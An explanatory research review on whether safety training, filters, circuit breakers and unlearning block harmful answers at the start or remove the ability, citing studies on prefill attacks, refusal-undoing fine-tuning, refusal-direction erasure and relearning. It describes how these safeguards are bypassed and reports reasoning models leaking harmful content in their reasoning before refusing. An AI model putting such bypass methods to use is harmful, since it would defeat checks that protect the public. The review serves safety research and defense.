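# Do AI safety methods block the start of a behavior or remove the ability to complete it?

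## What is the difference between blocking a behavior and removing the ability behind it?

Large language models are programs, trained on large amounts of text, that answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. People could misuse some of what the models learn, such as how to attack computer networks, so developers use a range of safety methods to keep models from passing it on. Testers usually judge such a method by sending the model a set of harmful requests and recording the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that yield a harmful answer under a given test condition.

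A model can show a low rate of unwanted behavior for more than one reason. It may decline to start an answer that it could have written, or it may start and be unable to finish. The difference is seldom visible in ordinary use. It matters once someone gets past the refusal, or obtains the model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves) and trains it further.

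### Starting and finishing

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the request and the answer so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the answer and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities assigned to each of its tokens.

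That product splits in two. Say that a harmful answer starts when the model begins to give the harmful content, and finishes when it has given enough to be of use. No answer can finish without starting, so:

P(harmful answer) = P(start) × P(finish, given a start)

This is the chain rule of probability and holds for any model. The choice of where an answer "starts" changes the sizes of the two factors but not their product.

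The distinction is informative because models tend to continue what they have begun. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, using two of Meta's open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, before any safety training. They paired each of 256 harmful instructions with one refusal and one harmful answer, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each next token. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then stayed higher. A method that changes only the opening can therefore change much of what follows, and experiments are needed to determine how much refusal training changes beyond the opening.

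An entry gate is whatever decides whether a model begins a behavior, for example whether it refuses or complies at the start of an answer. Downstream competence is the knowledge and skill the model needs to complete the behavior. A method that leaves the start alone may still make the model less likely to finish, through either suppression along the path or removal. Suppression along the path disrupts the answer after it starts but leaves the competence recoverable. After removal, the model must learn the competence again, which takes about as much training as it would for a model that never had it.

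The standard for removal is therefore another model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) use the term "oracle" for a model trained on the same data after filtering out everything directly related to the unwanted ability.

### Four safety methods

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests with replies like "I cannot help with that." It does this by training the model further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers.

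A filter is a classifier that checks a model's inputs and outputs and stops exchanges it scores as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a system that checks the request and then the answer as the model generates it, partly with probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breakers, which also work on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes and generates text. Further training pushes the activations associated with harmful text away from their original pattern. If the model begins a harmful answer, it then produces incoherent text or a refusal.

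Unlearning trains a model to lose the effect of certain data, called the forget set, while keeping its performance on a retain set unchanged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says unlearning aims to "actively suppress harmful capabilities", which is a more modest goal than the removal its name suggests.

The evidence does not support classifying refusal training simply as blocking and unlearning as removal. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, separates methods intended to remove from those intended only to suppress, but what a method is intended to do is a poor guide to what it does. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested a model after unlearning of facts about fictitious authors. When the researchers supplied the opening of the answer sentence, up to but not including the author's name, the model still filled in the correct name with high accuracy,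 for a leakage score of 0.9. In this case, unlearning had mostly blocked the behavior by making the sentence harder to begin.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. A model with no safety treatment starts a harmful answer with probability 0.8 and, once it has started, finishes it with probability 0.9. Three other versions of the model have each had a different safety treatment.

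| Model (invented figures) | Start | Finish once started | Harmful answers in ordinary testing | Harmful answers after a prefill | Finish once started, after brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gated | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Suppressed | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.8 |
| Ability removed | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

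In 1,000 requests, the untouched model gives about 720 harmful answers and each treated model gives about one. Distinguishing a harmful-answer rate of 0.0009 from one of 0.0008 by counting would take more than half a million requests to each model. Counting cannot distinguish the suppressed model from the model without the ability, because their rates are the same. Someone reading the transcripts would notice that the gated model declines while the other treated models start to answer and then fail, but a score that records only harm does not capture this difference.

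A prefill is text placed at the start of the model's own answer, which the model must then continue. It raises the chance of starting a harmful answer to 1. If each model treats the supplied opening as it would its own, the gated model now gives harmful answers nine times in ten, while the suppressed model and the model without the ability still give them one time in a thousand. A couple of dozen requests would be enough to show this difference.

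To tell suppression from removal, the tester has to change the weights. After the same small amount of further training, the suppressed model completes the behavior eight times in ten, because the training only had to undo a disruption, while the model without the ability has barely improved. Fine-tuning alone would not have distinguished all three treated models, because a little of it also undoes refusal training, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. If the behavior returns quickly after training, that suggests the ability survived, but it doesn't show whether a gate or a disruption had been hiding it.

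Real models behave in roughly this way. Zou and colleagues tested the refusal-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful requests from a standard test set. It gave harmful answers 12.4% of the time without an attack and 84.9% of the time after a prefill, which matches the pattern of the gated model. With circuit breakers added, the rates were 1.2% and 3.3%, so the prefill rarely got the model to finish a harmful answer. These two rates are equally consistent with the ability being suppressed and with it being removed.

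*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) examines whether tests can distinguish a model that never learned a fact from one that still holds it after unlearning. Kaleem taught two small models the birthplaces of invented people, then made two versions to compare. One had never learned some of the birthplaces. The other had learned them and then undergone unlearning with its lower layers frozen, so the facts are still present by construction. Kaleem scored each test by its AUROC, the chance that a fact picked at random from one version scores higher than one picked from the other; 0.5 means the test cannot separate them. Ordinary answers gave 0.51 to 0.58, and the gain from relearning gave 0.65 to 0.80. Relearning therefore does separate the versions, but with a good deal of overlap, and the larger of the two models has only about 600 million parameters.

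Lee and colleagues trained a small model on English and Korean, then trained it to imitate an oracle model that had seen only English until their outputs almost matched. When both were then trained on Korean, the imitator relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. They found the same with multiplication and division. Two models can therefore give almost identical outputs while one still has most of what it needs for an ability the other lacks, and better test questions would not have revealed the difference.

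### What each test holds fixed

In a prefill test, the tester supplies the opening of the model's answer and varies it while keeping the weights and the request the same. Qi and colleagues ran such a test on 330 harmful requests, changing only how many tokens of a harmful answer they supplied. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) points out that the prefill comes after the request, so it cannot change anything the model has already computed over the request. The prefill also doesn't teach the model how to comply. Success after a prefill is therefore good evidence that the model already had the ability, at least when the supplied text does not contain the substance of the answer.

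A continuation test places a model partway through a course of action and records whether it carries on. The weights and the task again stay fixed, but the tester varies a longer history, often several turns of apparent earlier work by the model. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the inserted turns show serious misconduct. A model may stop because it lacks the competence to go on, or because it has decided afresh not to. It may also stop because it recognises the inserted turns as foreign, as models sometimes do. Claude Opus 4.5, asked afterwards, said they were not its own in 88% of these transcripts. A model that stops for that reason might have continued misconduct of its own.

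Fine-tuning recovery is the return of a suppressed ability after a small amount of further training. To test for it, the tester trains the model further, varying the amount or kind of training, and keeps the questions the same. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contrasts fine-tuning with prefilling. A prefill gets around the refusal without teaching the model anything specific to harmful answers, whereas fine-tuning can teach it how to produce them. The test may therefore teach the ability it is meant to detect, so its result means little unless a model that never had the ability gets the same training. That comparison yields a relearning cost, the number of training steps or tokens needed to bring an ability to a fixed reference level.

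### Gap recovered

Studies of recovery often report a single number, the share of the lost accuracy that came back:

gap recovered = (after − suppressed) / (original − suppressed)

Here "original" is the accuracy before the safety treatment, "suppressed" is the accuracy after it, and "after" is the accuracy once the tester has probed or trained the model. In the invented example, the suppressed model's chance of finishing rises from 0.001 to 0.8, against an original 0.9, so it recovers 89% of the gap. The model without the ability recovers 1%. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recounts that Burns and colleagues used a measure of this form in 2023 to find how much of a strong model's performance remains after a weaker supervisor trains it.

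Two real examples use the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3-8B scored 64.8% originally, 38.9% after a simple form of unlearning, and 61.0% after 25 steps of further training, which recovered about 85% of the gap. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, covers a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations on the data to be forgotten. Its accuracy had dropped from 73.2% to 28.0%, and intervening on its activations, without any training, raised accuracy to 53.9%, recovering 57% of the gap.

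Neither percentage directly measures usable knowledge. The post's author read a small sample of the written answers behind the newly correct choices, and only 40% of the RMU model's answers gave reasoning that supported the choice.

The gap recovered is different from the "recovery rate" of at least 88% that Deeb and Roger (2024) report in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Their rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Because this ratio does not start from zero, an 88% recovery rate does not mean that 88% of the gap was recovered. Blind guessing on four-way questions scores 25%, and the RMU model just described had 38% of its original accuracy before any recovery.

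### Matters of degree

The four categories have no sharp boundaries, because the probabilities of starting and finishing a behavior can take any value. A gate may block the behavior nine times in ten, and an ability may be weakened without being removed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, places this partial loss at its own level between behavioral suppression and true forgetting. Kaleem found models in this intermediate state. After one common unlearning method, they relearned the birthplaces more slowly than the models with frozen layers, but much faster than a model that had never been trained on them. Lee and colleagues can control where a model falls between suppression and removal. They add noise to an unlearned model's weights and then retrain it to reproduce its own earlier outputs, and more noise brings the result closer to removal.

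Researchers also draw the line between blocking and removal in different places. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) treats RMU as erasure because Gemma-2-9b's score on a test of whether it still recognised the facts fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for things it had never known. The definition of removal used here depends on how hard relearning is, so that result is not enough to show removal, and Kaleem's RMU model relearned its facts faster than the model that had never undergone unlearning. Deeb and Roger set the strictest standard. They count the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948, as fully removed only if the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from chance differences, had the true year been 1949.

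## How far into an answer does refusal training reach?

Refusal training mostly changes how a model begins its answer to a harmful request, and has much less effect on what the model writes after that. Qi and colleagues call this "shallow safety alignment", meaning that training changed the model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to produce a refusal. They call alignment deep if the model can still recover after a harmful opening.

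The experiments used Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Each comes in a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and a chat version, which has also been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The 330 test requests came from the HEx-PHI benchmark. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

### Comparing two models token by token

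KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is the chat model's distribution over the next token and q is the base model's, then

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models make the same prediction, and it grows as the chat model favors tokens to which the base model gave little probability.

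Suppose only two next tokens are possible, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04 and the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90, the divergence is about 2.05 (using natural logarithms). If, further into the answer, the chat model gives two possible tokens 0.50 each and the base model gives them 0.48 and 0.52, the divergence is about 0.0008.

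Qi and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards to write a harmful answer to each request. They then ran these answers through the base and chat versions of Llama and Gemma and computed how far the two versions' next-token predictions diverged at each position. For both models, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. Partway through a harmful answer, the chat version predicted the next token much as the base version did.

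This comparison captures every difference between the two versions, including the effects of instruction training, so even the small divergence at later tokens may have little to do with safety. It also doesn't show how much a given shift in probabilities changes behavior. To find that out, the researchers had to change the opening of the answer and see what followed.

### Changing the opening

Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of their harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they started the base model's answers with a similar refusal, it became nearly as safe as the chat model, despite having no refusal training. The most effective openings reduced the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for base Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for base Gemma. The least effective openings reduced the rates to 16.4% and 14.1%, respectively. Base models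 have evidently learned from ordinary text that people who say they can't help seldom go on to help, so a developer can get most of the measured safety by teaching a model to open with a refusal.

Supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer raised the chat models' rate of harmful answers from almost zero to more than 50%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate was 42.1% after five tokens and 57.0% after 40, so most of the rise came within the first five. The remaining 43% of answers at 40 tokens were not necessarily refusals, because the strict grading also excludes weak or partial help.

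Further training had a similar effect. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small set of harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and tested it as they went:

| Training steps | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

Six updates probably did not teach the model the content of harmful answers across the benchmark's 11 categories. The updates were also largest at the first few tokens, where the model's predictions changed most.

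Harmless training data weakened refusal too. Training on summarizing conversations raised the harmful rate to 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suggest that because the summaries lack the chat model's stock opening phrases, the first updates greatly change how the model generates the opening tokens of its answers, including refusals. They did not test this explanation separately.

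They did test whether protecting the opening would protect the refusals. During fine-tuning they multiplied the usual update at each token t by a weight:

w = 2σ(βΔ), where Δ = log p_chat − log p_new

Here p_chat and p_new are the probabilities that the original chat model and the model being trained give to the token in the training example, σ is the logistic function, and β sets the strength of the constraint. The weight starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as p_new rises above p_chat. This stops learning on that token, and a larger β stops it sooner.

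After training on harmful examples, the model's harmful rate was 4.6% with a strong constraint on the first five tokens and a weak one afterwards, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. A weak constraint on every token gave 86.2%. A strong constraint on every token gave 0.5%, but it also limited what the model could learn. After training on math word problems, the model solved only 2.1% of them, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. It still learned to summarize conversations and write database queries, though less well than with ordinary fine-tuning. The study's best evidence that refusal depends on the opening is that strongly constraining only the first five tokens was enough to preserve it. This safeguard suits a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers, but someone who has the weights can train without it.

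### Newer and larger models

The weakness has persisted in models newer than Llama-2 and the first Gemma models. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 models from six developers, including Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They used 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried each request 115 times with different prefills, and counted a success if two automated graders judged any of the answers substantially helpful.

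By this measure, the attack success rate was close to 100% for nearly every model. The measure is generous, and the figures are not directly comparable with those of Qi and colleagues, which come from a different test. Repeated asking alone explains some of the successes. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests when the researchers tried each one 115 times without a prefill. But five of the six large recent models that the study examines most closely also gave harmful answers to at least 74% of requests when the researchers used a single type of prefill, with five attempts per request.

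Larger models were about as vulnerable as smaller ones from the same family, except in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, where the larger models were more vulnerable.

Some reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, were a partial exception. Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful answers to 75% of the requests across all attempts, and gpt-oss-120b to only 25% when the prefill was placed in its reasoning. gpt-oss usually went on to explain in its reasoning why the request was not allowed. Struppek and colleagues then wrote prefills tailored to these two models, which raised the success rates to 84% and 92%, respectively. Several other reasoning models wrote the harmful content in their reasoning and refused only in the final answer, so a user who can read the reasoning still gets the content.

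### Why training permits the shortcut

The two usual forms of refusal training give a model little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. In supervised training, the model imitates example answers, and people don't naturally write answers that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so there is almost nothing to penalize. Qi and colleagues point out that neither process specifies how far into an answer the safety training should reach.

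Lyu and colleagues add an account of what happens inside the training itself. They had found that a base model continues a refusal readily once it has begun, and a token that the model already predicts with confidence has little to teach it. Suppose that beyond some position the model gives each next token of the refusal a probability above 1 − ε. They prove that the gradient of the model's predictions there, which governs how much training can change them, is smaller than

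C√(2ε)

where C is a constant that limits how strongly the weights affect the model's raw scores for each token. If ε is 0.02, the bound is 0.2C, and it shrinks to zero as the model becomes certain. The same reasoning covers supervised training and direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The proof assumes near-certainty, which real models do not reach. Lyu and colleagues describe a probability of about 0.5 as high for ordinary language. At that probability, the bound equals C and rules nothing out. The theorem therefore makes the mechanism plausible but does not show that it explains actual chat models.

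*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes refusal training's concentration on early tokens to the structure of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that produce them receive updates from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of loss changes predictions much further into the answer with different training examples.

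### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues made such examples by joining the first part of a harmful answer to a refusal. In half of the examples the harmful part was 1 to 100 tokens long, and the other half had only the refusal. The refusal often interrupts the harmful answer mid-sentence, which gives the model practice at stopping. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples made from 256 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. As they had hoped, the model diverged more from the base model at later tokens. Its usefulness fell only slightly, with graders preferring its answers to those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

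Two other groups have since repeated the training and tested it in more ways. Lyu and colleagues used longer prefills and placed harmful text later in the answer, after a refusal had already begun. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, applied the training to four families of models. They also measured the effect of suppressing the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations on which refusal depends.

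| Study and model | Test condition | Harmful answers without recovery training | With recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5-token prefill | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40-token prefill | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Lyu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100-token prefill | 84.3% | 20.9% |
| Lyu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful tokens after a refusal has begun | 85.8% | 34.3% |
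| Xie and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Prefill | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal direction suppressed | 83.5% | 77.7% |
| Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

In the rows from Lyu and colleagues and from Xie and colleagues, the model "without" recovery training had extra ordinary refusal training, so more refusal training alone does not explain the gain. Recovery training works well in the situation it trains the model for. It works less well as the harmful text gets longer or appears somewhere unexpected, and it does little once the tester interferes with refusal directly.

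Lyu and colleagues repaired one of these weaknesses by training on harmful text at many positions. For each example, they chose the position from which the current model was most likely to continue. The share of harmful answers in their late-text test fell to between 2.7% and 5.9%, depending on the length of the text. Their version did no better than the original against ordinary prefills.

### Checking again partway through

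At greater depths recovery training fades further. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that models with this training refused only about 40% of the time after a 500-token harmful prefill. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut one model's refusals at 100 tokens from 90% to 10%. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers regard as strongly aligned beyond the opening, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. (They looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, which is not the same as grading the answer for harm.)

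Their alternative does not change the model's weights. In chat models, a marker opens the assistant's turn, and refusal training teaches the models to refuse immediately after it. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that the marker might therefore prompt a refusal anywhere in an answer. At intervals during an answer, their software copies the text so far, adds the marker to the copy and has the model continue it for up to 20 tokens. If these tokens contain a refusal, the answer stops; otherwise, the software discards the copy and the answer continues. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500-token prefills.

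A second version applies a probe to the model's activations at the inserted marker, before the model writes anything more. The researchers trained the probe on about 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations. On open models it detected nearly all of the harmful answers at every depth tested, up to 2,500 tokens, with very few false alarms on standard benchmarks. Probes that read the latest token of the answer were consistently less accurate. The signal also outlasted the refusals under fine-tuning. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the probe still detected more than 99% of harmful answers, and after fine-tuning on harmful data it detected about 90% on Gemma-2-9b.

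Models that continue a harmful answer therefore still represent it internally as harmful, at least in a form that a trained classifier can detect. During ordinary generation, that information has little influence after the opening. Any-Depth Alignment uses it by checking repeatedly, so a little harmful text can appear between checks. The method also requires whoever runs the model to leave the checks on, so it is useful on a company's own servers but offers little protection once the weights are public.

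### Making the early decision explicit

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that the opening of a reply decides most of what follows, and try to use that opening better. Before each reply, their model writes a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse. They train it by reinforcement learning on conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns, mixed with harmless ones. In one version, the reward depends only on whether the written decision in the last turn matches whether the conversation is known to be harmful or harmless. In another, a separate model judges the reply.

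Across five benchmarks of such conversations, the simpler version raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Both models also refused more harmless requests. On one test designed to provoke such refusals, the rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. The attacks followed fixed scripts, so the results do not cover an attacker who adapts to the defense.

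The per-token divergence looks different from the one Qi and colleagues found. When Ma and colleagues compared the model before and after this training, the divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded once the reply was under way. They then overwrote the decision to see whether it controlled the reply. When they forced a decision to refuse, even the untrained model was safe every time. When they forced a decision to comply, the untrained model's safety collapsed but the trained models remained much safer, so training had changed the reply as well as the decision.

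In a last test, Ma and colleagues forced the models to decide to refuse, then supplied the start of a harmful reply. A few tokens of that reply undid most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama withstood more tokens and weakened gradually, while the trained Qwen did only slightly better than its untrained version. The researchers call the defense "shallow by construction" and limit their claims to attackers who control only the user's side of the conversation.

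### More gates or less competence?

These defenses all make a model less likely to finish a harmful answer, which could mean that they add places to stop or that they take away some of what the model needs. A little more notation separates the two. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the chances that the model turns back at successive points after the start, and let q be the chance that it could produce the content if it never turned back. Then, roughly,

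P(finish, given a start) = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ) × q

Ordinary refusal training affects whether the model starts to answer, before any of these terms apply. Recovery training raises the r's, and removing the ability to complete the answer would lower q. A long prefill skips the earlier r's, so protection that covers the first 100 tokens can fail against a 500-token prefill.

Any-Depth Alignment leaves q unchanged because it does not alter the weights. Less direct evidence suggests that recovery training also leaves q unchanged. Its training examples teach a model to refuse at a new place and contain nothing that would make it forget. With this training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never completed a harmful answer after a prefill. When Xie and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction, it did so 77.7% of the time, without any training that could have taught it the answers. Its low score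 in the prefill test had therefore come from turning back to refusal. In this report's terms, recovery training is suppression along the path, in the form of additional gates. The written decision in ShallowDefend is an entry gate with some suppression behind it.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also concludes that safety training in general makes harmful output less probable without eliminating the ability. It argues partly by analogy with research suggesting that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks changes how often a model uses its existing abilities rather than creating new ones. The direct measurements are stronger evidence, but none of these studies compares the training its treated model needs to relearn the knowledge with the training needed by a model that never had it, so they could have missed a small loss of competence.

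Prefill results can also make a model look less capable than it is. Struppek and colleagues found that prefills lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on a set of math problems by 10 to 54 percentage points when the model skipped its reasoning. They also compared successful prefilled answers with answers from versions of the same models that other developers had modified to stop refusing. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, an automated grader preferred the modified version's answers 92.2% of the time, rating them clearer and more complete, but for gpt-oss-120b it preferred the prefilled answers 86.9% of the time. A harmful answer after a prefill therefore shows that the model can do at least that much, but a poor answer may be poor because of the prefill.

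## Is refusal a separate mechanism from the ability to answer?

If refusal and the ability to answer are separate mechanisms, researchers should be able to damage either one and leave the other working, and they have tried both. There is strong evidence that disabling refusal leaves the ability to answer largely intact. Researchers can also damage the ability to write harmful answers while leaving refusal in place, but less cleanly, and how well this works seems to depend on how the developer trained the model.

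### The refusal direction

At each layer, a model's activations for a token form a list of several thousand numbers. If we treat this list as a point in space, a direction is a pattern in which the numbers change together. To find a direction tied to refusal, researchers average the activations separately for requests the model refuses and requests it answers, then take the difference. Erasing the direction means setting the activations' component along it to zero and leaving the rest unchanged.

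Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a single direction in the model's internal activations that controls refusal. Erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Erasing it hardly changed scores on tests of general ability, except on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

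Erasing a direction involves no training, so it can't have taught the models how to answer. They must already have had the ability but been blocked from starting an answer. The experiment by Xie and colleagues suggests that the same direction also controls whether a model continues at later points in an answer.

Later work has complicated the idea of a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that in 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, each able to control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, some based on safety and others on the model's limitations or an unclear request. The safety-related directions were closer to each other than to the rest. The directions differed, but adding them to the activations produced one shared trade-off between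 refusing and over-refusing. Erasing them left other components of refusal in place.

Much of the mechanism that triggers refusals may not be specific to safety. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared safety refusals with refusals made because the model doesn't know the answer. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts and tested six models. At the layer where the two refusal directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A classifier trained to spot safety refusals also spotted knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals spotted safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above chance. The researchers suggest that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing and that later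 layers specify the grounds.

These findings indicate that the refusal mechanism involves more than one direction, so a single edit may not remove all of it. None of them links this mechanism to the knowledge needed for an answer.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's internal signal for whether a request is harmful is distinct from its signal for whether to refuse. The paper examined activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. The evidence came from the model's mistakes, where it accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. When the model accepted a harmful request, the activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of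 the prompt they resembled those for harmless requests that it accepted. The earlier activations thus track harmfulness, and the later ones track whether the model is about to refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They asked models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction pushed the answer towards "No".

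That last result would be odd if the answer reflected the model's judgment, because pushing the model towards refusal would then make a request for a bomb seem harmless to it. Zhao and colleagues offer a more plausible explanation, which is that the refusal direction makes the model produce words that carry the meaning of refusal, including "No". The test is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment, because that direction favors "No" whatever the model judges.

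The separation helps explain some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. In the same paper, a detector built on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 classified persuasion-based jailbreaks with 75% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. The harmfulness signal also barely changed after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests, which agrees with the probe results from Any-Depth Alignment. But *HARC* (2026) found that jailbreaks can suppress both signals before the answer begins, and it proposes fine-tuning that ties the two together.

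### A gate built after pretraining

Refusal comes mainly from post-training, which turns a base model, pretrained on large amounts of text, into a chat model. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) traced this in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, which publishes copies saved at successive stages of training.

Before post-training, the model already had a direction that separated harmful from harmless requests, but its cosine similarity to the final refusal direction was only 0.155. Comparable random directions rarely exceed 0.07, so the earlier direction was a weak precursor of the refusal direction. It came no closer to the refusal direction in the later part of pretraining. By contrast, the activations that represent moral content had stabilized by the end of pretraining. Post-training rotated them once, to a similarity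 of about 0.76 with their earlier form, and did not change them further.

Erasing the refusal direction reduced OLMo-3's refusal rate from 0.25 to zero, while its accuracy on moral judgments barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.73. However, there was little refusal to remove, since the model had refused only a quarter of the requests to begin with.

In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, erasing the refusal direction lowered accuracy on moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.60, while erasing random directions left it at about 0.75. Refusal and moral judgment therefore overlap in this model, and erasing refusal can damage something besides refusal. This does not show that the ability to answer depends on the refusal mechanism, because judging right and wrong is different from being able to carry out a harmful request.

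Reblitz-Richardson also tested what refusal depends on by swapping parts of the activations between matched harmful and harmless requests. In OLMo-3, swapping the 16 main directions of moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgment but only 24% of the effect on refusal, so refusal there seemed to depend mainly on a narrow signal of harm. However, the test used only 42 pairs, and a confidence interval for the difference includes zero. In Llama, refusal depended on moral content about as broadly as moral judgment did.

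### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

All these experiments alter refusal and look at what remains. Orgad and colleagues instead looked for weights that a model needs to write harmful answers and set them to zero (pruning). Their main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

They started with 412 harmful requests and collected answers from a version of each model with refusal disabled. The loss on an answer is

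L = −log p(answer | request)

which is low when the model finds the answer likely. For each weight W, they computed a signed importance score, averaged over the answers:

I = W × ∂L/∂W

The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by about −I, where I is the weight's score. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.02. The score is −0.01, so zeroing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.01, making the harmful answer less likely. Strongly negative scores therefore mark weights that help produce harmful answers. Weights with positive scores make such answers less likely, so the method leaves them alone.

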